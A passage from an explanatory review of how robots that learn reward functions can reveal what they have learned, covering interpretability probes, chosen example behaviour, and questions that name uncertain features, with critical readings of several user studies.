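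When several things change together in a pair, a user can't tell from that pair alone which of them caused the difference in reward. In the coffee table example, suppose a network has learned the same preferences as the arm in the first table, and the laptop stands at the far end. The path beside the laptop scores 0.4 and the path down the middle scores −0.2. The arm is avoiding the person, who is 70 centimetres from the first path and 40 from the second, but a user could conclude that it likes being near laptops. A second pair that changes only the distance from the laptop would show whether that distance affects the reward.

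Randomising the parameters will change the two reward figures, since they come straight from the network, but it may not change what readers conclude. To test this, an engineer could show one group of readers pairs from the trained network and another group pairs from a randomised copy, then ask both groups to predict the trained network's rewards for new trajectories. If both do equally well, they are relying on their own ideas about the task.

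### Asking a language model for the missing feature

Neither a bright patch nor a pair of trajectories comes with a name. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, have a language model supply one. Their method, ALGAE, starts with a weighted sum of a few known features and adds missing ones in a loop:

1. The software learns weights from the user's demonstrations and plans the trajectory that scores best under them.
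2. It gives the language model this trajectory, labelled as incorrect, and a demonstration, labelled as correct. The prompt also describes the task, the positions of objects and the features already known, and asks for one new feature that explains the difference.
3. The language model writes code that calculates this feature from the recorded positions.
4. The software adds the feature, learns new weights and plans again. It stops when the planned trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

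In one simulated task, much like the coffee-table example, an arm had to keep a cup away from a laptop. The researchers then moved the laptop and scored the new trajectories from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). ALGAE scored 0.93. Using features that a language model proposed from the task description alone gave 0.54. Learning directly from the raw positions gave 0.38, the same as choosing trajectories at random. But when the missing feature was distance from the person and the person had moved, ALGAE scored 0.53, no better than a language model that produced both features and weights from the description alone. Each figure comes from three runs.

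ALGAE builds a new reward out of named features rather than translating an existing network into words. The code is a faithful record of that reward because the robot uses it. The feature names are less reliable, since "close to the table" can mean one thing to the user and another in the code. If an engineer instead showed a language model trajectories that an opaque network scored high and low, the answer would only be a hypothesis about the network, and she would have to test it by changing only the named feature.

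The language model's answer may also be a guess. In the arm task, the prompt described a fragile coffee cup and gave the positions of only a person, a laptop and the table. "Distance from the laptop" is an obvious answer even without the trajectories. To test for this, an engineer could randomise the reward network, generate new pairs and ask again. If the answer is still the laptop, it reflects the language model's general knowledge and not the network. The researchers acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's assumptions match what the user wants. Their experiments also used the true features, which a real robot doesn't have, to decide when to stop.

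*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) goes further in the same direction. A language model writes the whole reward function as a program and improves it through repeated selection until it fits expert trajectories. An engineer can read and test the program line by line. Merker and colleagues, whose robot asks about ambiguous features, start from a given list of candidate features, which a language model may have written. The robot can't ask about a feature that the list omits.

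### Looking inside the network

All the methods so far study the network from outside. Other research examines its *activations*, the values that its layers calculate on the way to an output. For reward networks, this research has mostly concerned language models. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures how much each internal component contributes along the direction of the final weights w. It was tested on two reward models for text, so it is unclear how well it would work for robots.

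Recent studies of robots look mainly at policies, particularly vision-language-action models, which have no separate reward function. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) still found relatively little work of this kind. The basic tool is a *linear probe*. As *Progress Probes P²* (2026) explains, researchers feed recorded observations into the policy, collect the activations of a layer and fit a weighted sum of them to predict a labelled quantity, such as whether the gripper holds a bowl.

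A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the robot may make little use of it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that all five vision-language-action models they tested encoded the user's instruction. Yet in four of them, the instruction had less influence than the image whenever the scene alone made the goal clear.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) try to establish both what an internal signal means and whether the robot uses it. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many signals, only a few of which are active at once. A signal receives a name from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next", if that description is true almost every time the signal is active. It keeps the name only if the description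 is also true at least 90% of the time in new episodes. When the researchers repeated the procedure on an untrained copy of one policy, no signal received a name.

Some naming methods fail this version of the randomisation check. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had a language model describe such signals in text models and measured how well the descriptions predicted where each signal would be active. In many cases, networks with random parameters scored about as well as trained ones. Signals in the random networks tended to respond to a single word, which is easy to describe accurately but reveals nothing about what a network has learned. Ahmed's procedure probably avoids this problem because its list contains only facts about the robot's task.

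Ahmed and colleagues test whether the robot uses a signal by holding that signal at a high value while the robot moves. In the policy OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 movement signals. In another policy, π0.5, the arm moved the opposite way. Raising one signal cut movement in the direction it was named for from 36% of steps to 6%. The name correctly described when the signal was active, but anyone who took the name for a command would have predicted the wrong movement.

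A signal named after an object can also follow the object's usual location instead. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of π0.5 during one task and inserted them while the robot faced another scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot repeated the movement from the first task. In a test on a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or on whatever block was there. Strengthening a single signal cannot show whether it follows the object or the location, because the two always appeared together in training.

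When a robot fails, the monitor that Ahmed and colleagues built also sends a record of which named signals were active to a separate language model, which writes the user a short note on what went wrong. For OpenVLA, between 85% and 89% of the notes' statements about grasping, holding, placing and movement matched that record. But the notes identified the correct type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a fixed rule applied to the same record. The researchers blame the list of concepts, which does not cover the task stages that would distinguish one kind of failure from another.

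## Showing what was learned through example behaviour

A robot can also explain its objective by acting on it. The user watches a few movements and infers the objective, without needing feature names, weights or heat maps. This kind of explanation feels natural because people routinely infer others' goals from their actions. But the user's conclusion depends on which movements she sees, and most movements reveal very little.

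### Why ordinary behaviour reveals so little

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, used a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway with one other car. The self-driving car's reward function had five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, change from the initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. The researchers varied the goal and the other car's position and speed to produce 21,216 scenes.

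In 14,144 of these, or two thirds, the car reaches its goal without interacting with the other car, according to Huang's thesis. Its driving style doesn't show in these scenes, just as it doesn't on the mostly empty road mentioned earlier. In the remaining scenes, the car has to choose between merging ahead of the other car and merging behind it, between overtaking a car in front and staying behind it, or between speeding up and changing lanes in response to a tailgater. A passenger who learns the car's style from everyday trips may wait a long time for such a scene.

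### Choosing examples by modelling the viewer

Huang, Held and their co-authors reversed the calculation that a robot uses to learn, so that the viewer infers the robot's reward function from its movements. The software simulates this inference and picks scenes that should lead the viewer to the correct reward function.

Let θ* be the robot's actual weights and θ any set of weights the viewer might consider. In each scene, the robot takes the trajectory ξ that scores best under θ*. After n scenes, the viewer's belief is

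P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · … · P(ξₙ | θ)

The software searches for the scenes that make P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) as large as possible. It adds one scene at a time, always the one that increases this probability most, and stops after ten scenes, or earlier if no other scene would increase it.

To do this, the software needs a value for P(ξ | θ), the probability the viewer would give a movement ξ if the robot had the weights θ. An *exact* viewer rules out θ as soon as the robot makes a movement that isn't the best one under θ. People can't do this, because they often can't tell the best movement from one that is nearly as good. The researchers therefore also modelled *approximate* viewers, who consider the distance d between the movement they saw and the one the robot would have made under θ. Some drop θ when d exceeds a threshold. Others only lower its probability, in proportion to exp(−λ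 · d), where λ sets how strongly the distance counts.

The researchers measured d in three ways: by the reward lost under θ, by the average physical distance between the two paths, or by whether they follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead. With the strategy measure, dropping θ and lowering its probability are equivalent, so there are five different approximate viewers.

The coffee arm shows how much the choice of scene matters. Its weights are 0 for distance from the laptop, 2 for distance from the person and −1 for path length. The user wants weights that also protect the laptop, which are 1.5, 0.5 and −1 in the same order. Suppose the viewer thinks both sets are equally likely. This table uses the approximate viewer based on lost reward, with λ = 5.

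| Scene | Path the arm takes | Path if it protected the laptop | Exact viewer's belief in the true weights | Approximate viewer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching layout | Detour | Detour | 50% | 50% |
| Laptop at the far end | Beside the laptop | Down the middle | 100% | 82% |

Neither viewer learns anything from the first scene. In the second, the laptop-protecting weights give the path beside the laptop a score of −0.5 and the middle path a score of −0.2, so d is 0.3. The probability of the wrong weights is therefore multiplied by exp(−1.5), or 0.22, and the probability of the true weights becomes 1 / 1.22, or 82%.

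A viewer who compares the paths by eye may learn less. If the paths are 20 centimetres apart on average, a viewer who notices only differences above 10 centimetres rules out the wrong weights, but one who notices only differences above 30 centimetres still considers the right and wrong weights equally likely.

The viewer's starting belief matters too. The user in the original story has watched the arm avoid the laptop many times. If this leads her to give the true weights only a 10% chance at first, the second scene raises this to 33%, and another equally revealing scene raises it to 69%. The driving experiment assumed that viewers had no such conviction and initially considered 1,000 random sets of weights equally likely.

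### What the driving study found

The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched scenes that the software had chosen for one of the six viewer models. Participants then saw six new scenes, and for each one they picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted as positive if they were right and negative if they were wrong, so confident mistakes scored lowest.

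Under the exact model, a single scene ruled out every wrong set of weights, so that group saw only one example. Most of the approximate models showed more examples but did not score much higher. The best one, which rules out weights by physical distance, scored significantly higher than the exact model (p = 0.025). However, the researchers had picked it as the best of five on the same data, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

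The practical alternative to choosing scenes is to let people watch whatever the car encounters, so another 28 people saw eight random scenes. The group taught with the best model scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23).

The reason was that participants who had seen the car use only one strategy, such as merging ahead, tended to think it always did so. They did worse on scenes where the car merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. The researchers therefore added examples until every strategy had appeared at least once. With 53 new participants in two groups, the expanded set of chosen examples beat the random scenes (p = 0.049), while random examples that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159). The first result is borderline, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

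These mistakes suggest that people also remember similar scenes and expect the same behaviour again. Huang compared several models with the participants' confidence ratings. The correlation was between 0.34 and 0.40 for models of pure reward inference, 0.40 for a model that only recalled similar scenes, and up to 0.61 for models that combined the two. The combined models assume that people expect a manoeuvre only if it fits the objective and resembles something they have seen. But this idea came from the same data, so it still needs to be tested with new viewers.

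### Starting from what the viewer expects

Lee (2024), in *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations*, reports that people often needed more effort to process examples that contained more information, so the most informative example may also be the hardest to understand. He therefore borrows the principle from education that material should be neither too easy nor too hard for the learner.

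His software samples reward functions from its model of the viewer's current belief. For each one, it works out what a viewer who believed it would expect the robot to do in various scenes, and compares that with what the robot would really do. The best next example surprises the viewer enough to teach her something, but not so much that she can't take it in.

Lee gives the example of a delivery robot that takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. A viewer can infer that, for the robot, crossing the mud is at least as bad as taking two extra steps. But the viewer can't tell how much worse it is, so she may expect the robot to take a longer detour as well. If the robot drives through the mud when a detour would take four extra steps, she learns that crossing it is at most as bad as taking four extra steps.

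Lee gave people lessons that became gradually more informative and asked them to predict the robot's behaviour in new scenes. Participants did better on concepts taught later but worse on those taught earlier. He suspects the lessons challenged people too early, with no check of what they had understood.

### Testing between lessons

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) adds such checks. Each unit teaches a few related concepts, such as the lower and upper limits on the penalty for crossing mud. The participant watches demonstrations and then predicts the robot's path in a new scene. If she gets it wrong, the software corrects her, shows a simpler demonstration of the same concept and keeps testing her until she gets it right.

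Wrong answers require a more flexible model of the viewer. Suppose the software assumes she has learned that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two steps, but her answer implies that it is less bad than that. No set of weights satisfies both conditions. The software therefore uses a *particle filter*, a large collection of possible beliefs, each with its own probability. A demonstration or an answer makes the beliefs that agree with it more probable and the others less probable, but eliminates none. A contradictory answer therefore shifts the software's estimate of what she believes.

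In a user study, this teaching reduced participants' *regret* by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the reward lost by following the path a participant predicted instead of the best one. The 43% reflects the tests, feedback and extra demonstrations together, so it does not show how much the choice of examples contributed. Lee's overview, written while the work was under review, gives 41%. It also reports that participants rated the method as more usable in only one of the two tasks.

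In a test for the coffee arm, the user would draw the path she expects it to take when the laptop is at the far end. She would draw the middle path, and the software would detect her misunderstanding before the arm carried any coffee near the laptop.

### Letting the viewer ask

A user can also choose some of the examples herself. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) presents AI Teacher, a system that shows selected examples and also lets the user ask what the robot would do in a given situation. The paper defines the user's knowledge as the share of situations in which she correctly predicts the robot's action.

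One of their robots works in a disaster area. It puts out the fire first, then clears debris, picks up a patient and drives to the hospital. A user who sees an ambulance might expect it to fetch the patient first. The software keeps a probability for each expectation the user might have. It also searches ahead through possible sequences of examples, because some examples are more informative when shown early.

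Qian and Unhelkar tested the system with people on three tasks. Participants learned more from selected examples combined with questions than from selected examples alone. The results also suggest that interactive teaching can help people form an accurate picture of the robot faster, and participants preferred it.

The system's list of hypotheses may still leave out what a user believes. In the experiments, the software created the list by rearranging the robot's own weights. For the coffee arm, rearranging 0, 2 and −1 gives six candidates. One would make the arm protect the laptop and ignore the person, but none would make it protect both, as the user thinks it does. The selected examples might therefore not reveal her mistake. She could discover it by asking about a table with the laptop at the far end, but she has no reason to ask if she feels sure of the answer. Qian and Unhelkar raise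 this problem with tools that rely only on users' questions.

AI Teacher works with more kinds of robot than the driving method because it shows single actions from any fixed policy, even a poor one. The driving method assumes that the robot always finds the best movement for its reward. Huang notes that the method therefore cannot be applied directly to policies trained by imitation or by trial and error, which may not be optimal for any reward.

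### Showing mistakes on purpose

Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to explain and correct it. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried this with two simulated robots, one that delivered packages and one that could ride a skateboard. Coloured shapes replaced objects such as mud, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about those objects.

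All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations and took tests on the same scenes. One group only predicted the robot's path, and a second also explained its prediction in writing. The third group saw a wrong path first, explained the mistake, and then gave and explained the right path. The wrong paths came from common errors in an earlier study. Everyone took a final test straight away, and 30 returned for another 24 to 36 hours later.

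Narayan found no support for any of the six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct predictions on the first test (p = 0.528) or the second (p = 0.873). Between the two tests, the average number of correct answers rose in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the group that did not. This difference was not significant either (p = 0.590), though Narayan presents it as a sign of better retention. Only 8 of the 13 people who explained their own predictions returned for the second test, so the improvement may partly reflect who returned. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

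The written explanations are still useful evidence about how people learn from examples. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 reasoned mainly from costs and rewards, and only two mainly copied earlier demonstrations. Those who reasoned about rewards generally predicted the robot's behaviour better. This supports modelling the viewer as someone who infers a reward, although the driving study suggests that people also rely on similar scenes they remember.

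In pilot studies, participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. A user's sense of having learned something therefore does not reliably show which examples corrected her beliefs.

### How a robot's manner changes the corrections it gets

A robot's everyday movements also shape what people expect from it, which affects how they teach it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm whenever it seemed to be going wrong. The arm followed a script, but participants believed it was learning from them.

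A competent version of the arm was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts and an incompetent one in 25%. The researchers also varied how the arm moved. *Predictable* motion took a short, efficient path. *Legible* motion exaggerated the direction of the target so that an observer could recognise the target early. *Illegible* motion first headed towards the wrong target.

Participants corrected the competent arm more readily than the incompetent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it more and correct it less. Participants needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent arm's good attempts, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent arm. They failed to correct 2.8% of the competent arm's bad attempts, compared with 11.3% for the incompetent arm. With legible or predictable motion, they also stepped in earlier when the arm was competent. The researchers suggest that people hold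 a capable robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

This is a problem for a robot that treats a lack of correction as approval. By these averages, participants did not correct about 21 of the incompetent arm's 64 attempts, and about five of those 21 (roughly a quarter) were heading for failure. The researchers report this share as 4%, which does not fit their other figures. Needless corrections also mislead a robot that treats every push as a sign that something is wrong.

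Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed. With only ten people for each combination of competence and motion, the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants who put more effort into a correction tended to make it more precise, but the link was weak. With the incompetent arm, it was weaker for legible motion than for predictable motion.

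Legible motion also explains much less than a set of chosen examples. It helps an observer see where the arm is going this time, but not how much importance the robot has learned to give the laptop relative to the person.

### What a chosen sample can hide

Every method that chooses examples depends on its model of the viewer. Huang used simulated viewers to test what happens when this model is wrong. Viewers who ignored acceleration or turning learned much less from the examples. When viewers were twice as reluctant to abandon a possibility as the software assumed, no set of examples taught them much.

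Under Huang's measure, viewers counted as correct if they understood how the robot weighed the features it used, whatever they believed about a feature it ignored. Viewers who considered such an extra feature appeared to learn just as well as before. However, a viewer could count as correct while wrongly believing that the coffee arm protects laptops, which is the mistake that leads to the accident.

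A chosen sample can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose the arm swings sharply to one side whenever a phone is on the table, and that one scene in a hundred has a phone. The software will choose such a scene only if the possible objectives in its model predict different movements there. If phones are not among the model's features, the presence of a phone will not affect which scenes it chooses. The user then sees varied, convincing examples and may become more confident in an arm she still misunderstands.

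While a robot is still learning, θ* is only its current best guess. The arm could make this visible by showing the paths that several likely sets of weights would produce in the same scene.

Random scenes from the user's own home would be useful to add, because choosing them doesn't depend on a model of what she believes. But they are inefficient for finding rare faults. Ten random scenes have less than a 10% chance of including the phone, and she would need to watch about 300 for a 95% chance. Verification tests are meant to find revealing situations in far fewer trials.

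## Asking questions and naming the uncertain feature

Example behaviour shows a user what the robot has learned. To teach it more, she also has to know what it is still unsure of. The robot can tell her by asking questions, but the questions can mislead her.

### Early signals of uncertainty

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) drew on research on child development to choose gesture, gaze and hesitation as signals that a learner could give its teacher. They worked with Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people play it. Players could attach a reward to an object, and many used this to hint at what the robot should pick up next. The software could not interpret these hints, and many players stopped giving them when nothing happened.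 The researchers argued that the learner should show more of its internal state, because teachers adapt to what they think it understands. In a later version of the game, described on the website CogSci Summaries, the robot looked at an object before using it, and looked longer when it was less certain.

Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, tried such signals on Simon, a humanoid robot that learned names for pairs of coloured paper shapes. A "snowman", for example, was a small circle above a large one. After each example, the software worked out which new example would best narrow down the possible definitions. Simon pointed at the piece to be replaced, looked towards a group of shapes and lit its ears in the colour of the replacement. If it pointed at the lower piece and looked at the small circles while its ears were red, this meant "Can we put the small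 red circle here?"

Seven of the nine people in this pilot study saw the gestures, and five of them misread them. Some thought Simon was pointing at an important shape or that red ears meant anger. The two people who understood the gestures taught Simon to an average accuracy of 94% in 20 minutes. The two who saw no gestures reached 80% in 25 minutes, and the five who misread them reached 71% in 32 minutes. The groups are far too small for firm conclusions. The people who saw no gestures worked through the shapes systematically, and the researchers suspect that the confusing gestures stopped others from doing the same.

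### How a useful question can mislead

In a preference query, the user also draws conclusions from which movements the robot chose to show her. If the two movements differ in some feature, she may think the robot is unsure about that feature. She could therefore misread the query, even though it shows complete movements and so looks harder to misread than a pair of red ears.

Habibian and colleagues show how a robot's question can mislead the user. Their dish-stacking robot has learned where the plates go but not how high to carry them. To learn as much as possible from one answer, it shows the user two motions at very different heights. In one, the plate stays close to the table and ends up on the stack, while in the other it stays high all the way, so it never reaches the stack. The user's answer teaches the robot a lot about height, but she now thinks it hasn't learned where the plates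 go.

A question chosen only to inform the user may, conversely, teach the robot nothing. The robot could stack both plates correctly, carrying one from low to high and the other from high to low. The user would see that the robot is unsure what height to use. But both paths have the same average height, so the robot would learn nothing from her answer.

The researchers solve this by choosing questions that serve both purposes. In the dishes example, one plate stays low and the other starts high, but both end up on the stack.

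To find such questions, the software needs a model of how people interpret them. It starts from the summary of the robot's belief described earlier, which gives a mean and a spread for each feature, and calls this summary z. It then calculates the same figures for the movements in a question Q. The model assumes that people expect the two to match:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the means and spreads of the features across the movements in the question. A user who sees a question can apply this rule backwards to infer z.

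Suppose the robot is unsure only about height, but she starts out thinking it is equally likely to be unsure about height alone or about both height and stacking. The figures below are invented. Stacking distance is 0 on the stack and 1 far from it, and height also runs from 0 to 1. The calculation assumes the constant of proportionality is the same for both possibilities.

| Question | Stacking distances | Heights | Belief in the truth after one question | After three such questions |
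|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen only to learn | 0 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 39% | 20% |
| Chosen to learn and reveal | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 58% | 73% |

One question changes her belief only slightly, but a series of misleading questions would leave her fairly sure of something false.

The software then picks the question that maximises a sum of two terms:

I(θ*; q | Q) + λ · b(z*)

The first term is the information the robot expects the answer q to give about the user's true weights θ*. The second is the probability b that the user would assign to the robot's actual summary z* after seeing the question. The designer sets λ. When λ is zero, the robot chooses questions only to learn, and when λ is very high, it chooses them only to reveal what it has learned.

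As teaching continues, each answer leaves the robot less to learn, so the first term shrinks towards zero and the questions increasingly serve to inform the user. Habibian and colleagues prove this for a user whose preferences stay the same and whose answers always match those preferences.

### What people inferred from the questions

One hundred simulated users each answered 20 questions from either a robot arm or a self-driving car. Questions chosen only to speed up the robot's learning, or only to inform users about the robot, did no better than random questions at the other task. Combined questions, chosen for both purposes, did about as well at each task as the method designed for that task alone. The combined questions worked when users remembered only the last three questions, but not when users remembered only one.

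These simulations can't show that real people read questions this way, because the simulated users followed the same model that the software used to choose the questions. An earlier online survey of 50 people tested that model. Participants watched a robot arm ask revealing questions about its height, its distance from a ball and whether it should end above a bowl, then rated how well it understood each preference. Their ratings correctly separated the preferences the arm had learned from those it was unsure about, whether it was unsure about one or two (p < 0.001). Participants saw only revealing questions, so the survey doesn't show how much worse other questions would have been.

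In that comparison, ten people taught a real robot arm three tasks, once with questions chosen only for learning and once with combined questions. They found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing. Their ratings of the arm's final behaviour did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question (p = 0.233), but a study of ten people could have missed a modest loss in learning.

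Ten more people then faced two practical decisions. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the arm from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions chosen only for learning, participants were undecided about everything, including the two preferences the arm had learned. After 12 combined questions, they recognised that the arm had learned where to put the cup but not which cup to pick up.

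In the other task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the arm was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. With questions chosen only for learning, participants never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all 12. With combined questions, they stopped after about six. This saved time, but every arm in the task learned successfully, so the result doesn't show whether combined questions would keep people from deploying a robot too early.

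Some participants also said they didn't know what to concentrate on. They weren't sure which movement to pick if one had the right height and the other had the right stacking. Habibian and colleagues had expected people to choose based on whichever feature mattered more to them. In a separate online survey of 50 people, questions that showed the robot's uncertainty about one preference at a time were no clearer than questions that covered everything at once. But that survey asked people only to interpret the questions, not to answer them. A robot could make this clear by naming the feature it is asking about.

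### Finding the feature that the demonstrations neglected

Merker and colleagues' method, published in May 2026, does this when the robot learns from demonstrations. It addresses an ambiguity that more demonstrations of the same kind can't resolve. If the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time, the user may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. Ordinary software would infer that she doesn't care about the laptop.

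The method, called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, works in five steps.

The software calculates the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. A feature that the user controlled carefully should vary little.

**Deciding what counts as a high variance.** A variance means little by itself, because some features naturally vary more than others. The software therefore simulates teachers for every possible combination of features a teacher might care about. For each feature, it then builds two *reference distributions*, which show the variances to expect from teachers who care about that feature and from teachers who don't.

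**Choosing the neglected features.** The software compares every possible set of underspecified features. For each set, it multiplies together the likelihoods of the observed variances, then multiplies the result by a prior probability and picks the set with the highest total. Suppose the coffee arm has to judge only two features. Under the reference distributions, the observed variation in laptop distance has a likelihood of 0.6 if the user neglected it and 0.1 if she attended to it. For height above the table, the figures are 0.2 and 0.8. With equal priors, the calculation gives:

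| Underspecified features | Product of likelihoods | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 11% |
| Laptop distance | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 69% |
| Height above the table | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 3% |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 17% |

The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so the researchers first remove features that seem irrelevant. They ask a language model whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task, and tell it to answer no if this is unclear. The robot then doesn't ask the user about irrelevant features, such as the distance to a fork, but it also won't ask about something that matters to this user and not to most people.

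The software puts the chosen feature into a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." The robot then asks for new demonstrations that take this feature into account.

The software learns from both sets of demonstrations by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient β in each set. In the original demonstrations, β is low for the laptop and high for every other feature, and in the new ones these values are reversed. The software therefore learns the laptop's weight mainly from the new demonstrations and the other weights mainly from the original ones.

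In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five extra ones, this method generally recovered the true reward faster than requests about randomly chosen features. The benefit depended on which feature the teacher had neglected. Neglecting height above the table did little harm, because trajectories that were good on the other three features often stayed low too.

### What naming the feature changed

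To test the sentence with people, the researchers asked 12 participants to guide a real Franka robot arm carrying a mug. They told everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant taught the arm under three conditions. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the rollout condition, it first carried out the task as it had learned it so far. In the explanation condition, it named the underspecified feature, which was distance from the person in one task and from the laptop in the other. An experimenter read the robot's sentences aloud.

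After each condition, the software combined the participant's demonstrations with a fixed initial set and learned a new reward. The researchers measured the resulting change in the true reward of the trajectories the robot would favour, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best test trajectories. True reward rose by 0.021 with an explanation, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after a rollout. The explanation condition was significantly better than both others (p < 0.001), though the gain was only about 2% of the scale.

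This comparison changed two things at once, because the software used the separate β values only in the explanation condition. When the researchers treated all demonstrations alike, reward in the explanation condition fell by 0.017, about as much as in the others. When they used the separate values in every condition, the explanation condition still did best, but the differences were not significant (all p ≥ 0.183). The study therefore supports using the sentence and the reweighting together, but doesn't establish that the sentence alone leads people to give better demonstrations.

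The researchers defend the package by arguing that the software can assume people paid attention to the laptop only if the robot asked them to. The demonstrations partly support this. In the explanation condition, nearly all participants reported emphasising the named feature, but after a rollout, participants often misidentified the underspecified feature.

But participants paid less attention to everything else. When the robot named distance from the person, participants differed 3.4 times as much in their distance from the laptop as they did without guidance, and 1.9 times as much in how upright they kept the mug. The instructions encouraged this by asking people to focus only on what the robot didn't understand. This inattention probably also explains why the reweighting mattered so much. Without it, the software treated people's carelessness as evidence of what they wanted.

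The sentence was also ambiguous. On average, participants hardly moved the arm further from the named object, but they differed more from one another. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved the arm closer than before. Others moved it as far away as they could. The sentence names a feature but not what the robot currently plans to do about it, so the user can't tell whether the robot is too close or too far away. The researchers suggest showing the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name.

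Participants didn't clearly favour explanations. Their average workload score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 25.6 with an explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after a rollout, but the differences were not significant. Five people preferred explanations, five preferred rollouts and two preferred no guidance. Those who preferred rollouts often found it easier to correct a movement they had just seen than to respond to a description, while those who preferred explanations liked having only one thing to think about.

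### Adding the explanation to a preference query

If a user neglected the laptop because she was struggling to control several things at once, asking her to guide the arm again may not help much. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, their October 2026 follow-up, Merker, Walker and Bobu let the robot produce the movements instead. The user only chooses between two of them, with a sentence naming the feature to consider.

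The robot still starts from what it learned from her demonstrations, but the software first edits that belief. It sorts the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they left underspecified and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps the estimates for the well-taught features. For underspecified ones, it discards the estimate and treats every weight as equally likely, within a limit on the overall size of the weights. For irrelevant ones, it pulls the weight towards zero. The pull grows with the number of times, out of ten queries, that a language model labels the feature irrelevant. The researchers call the result an *informed prior*.

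Suppose the demonstrations have led the coffee arm's software to believe fairly firmly that the laptop's weight is about zero. A standard method would keep this belief and use its first questions to undo it. With the informed prior, nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the laptop, so a search for the most informative question picks two movements that differ in their distance from the laptop.

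The edit also makes the robot's sentence "I am uncertain about the laptop" more faithful, because it makes the robot uncertain. Without the edit, the sentence would fairly describe the teaching but not the robot's belief, which might be confident and wrong.

When the robot names a feature, the software assumes that the user's answer depends on that feature alone. This can go wrong if she considers anything else. Take the user from the first coffee-table example, whose weights are 1.5 for distance from the laptop and −1 for path length. The robot asks her to compare two paths that are equally far from the person:

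| Path | From laptop | Length | Her score for laptop distance alone | Her score for both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.9 |

If she considers only the laptop, she will tend to pick A. If she also considers the length, she will slightly prefer B. Suppose she picks B, and the software assumes that she considered only the laptop. With β = 5, it will calculate that a weight of −1.5, which means she wants the cup near the laptop, is about 4.5 times as likely as her true weight of 1.5.

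One participant in the researchers' user study had this very difficulty and was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

### How the combined method performed

The simulations covered 20 combinations of scene and underspecified features. With the informed prior but no explanation, the robot outperformed standard preference learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the robot carried a utensil past a stove and a person. The method therefore helps most when the user will answer only a few questions.

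Adding explanations had mixed effects. When one feature was underspecified, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because each answer gives information about the named feature but not about how to balance it against the others. The length of the weight vector also can't exceed 1, so as one weight grows, the rest may have to shrink. Suppose four features should each have a weight of 0.5. If repeated questions about the laptop push its weight up to 0.9, the other three can be no more than about 0.25 each if they are equal. The arm would then treat the laptop as more than three times as important as keeping the cup upright. The researchers suggest widening the user's attention again as the uncertainty shrinks, but they haven't yet determined when.

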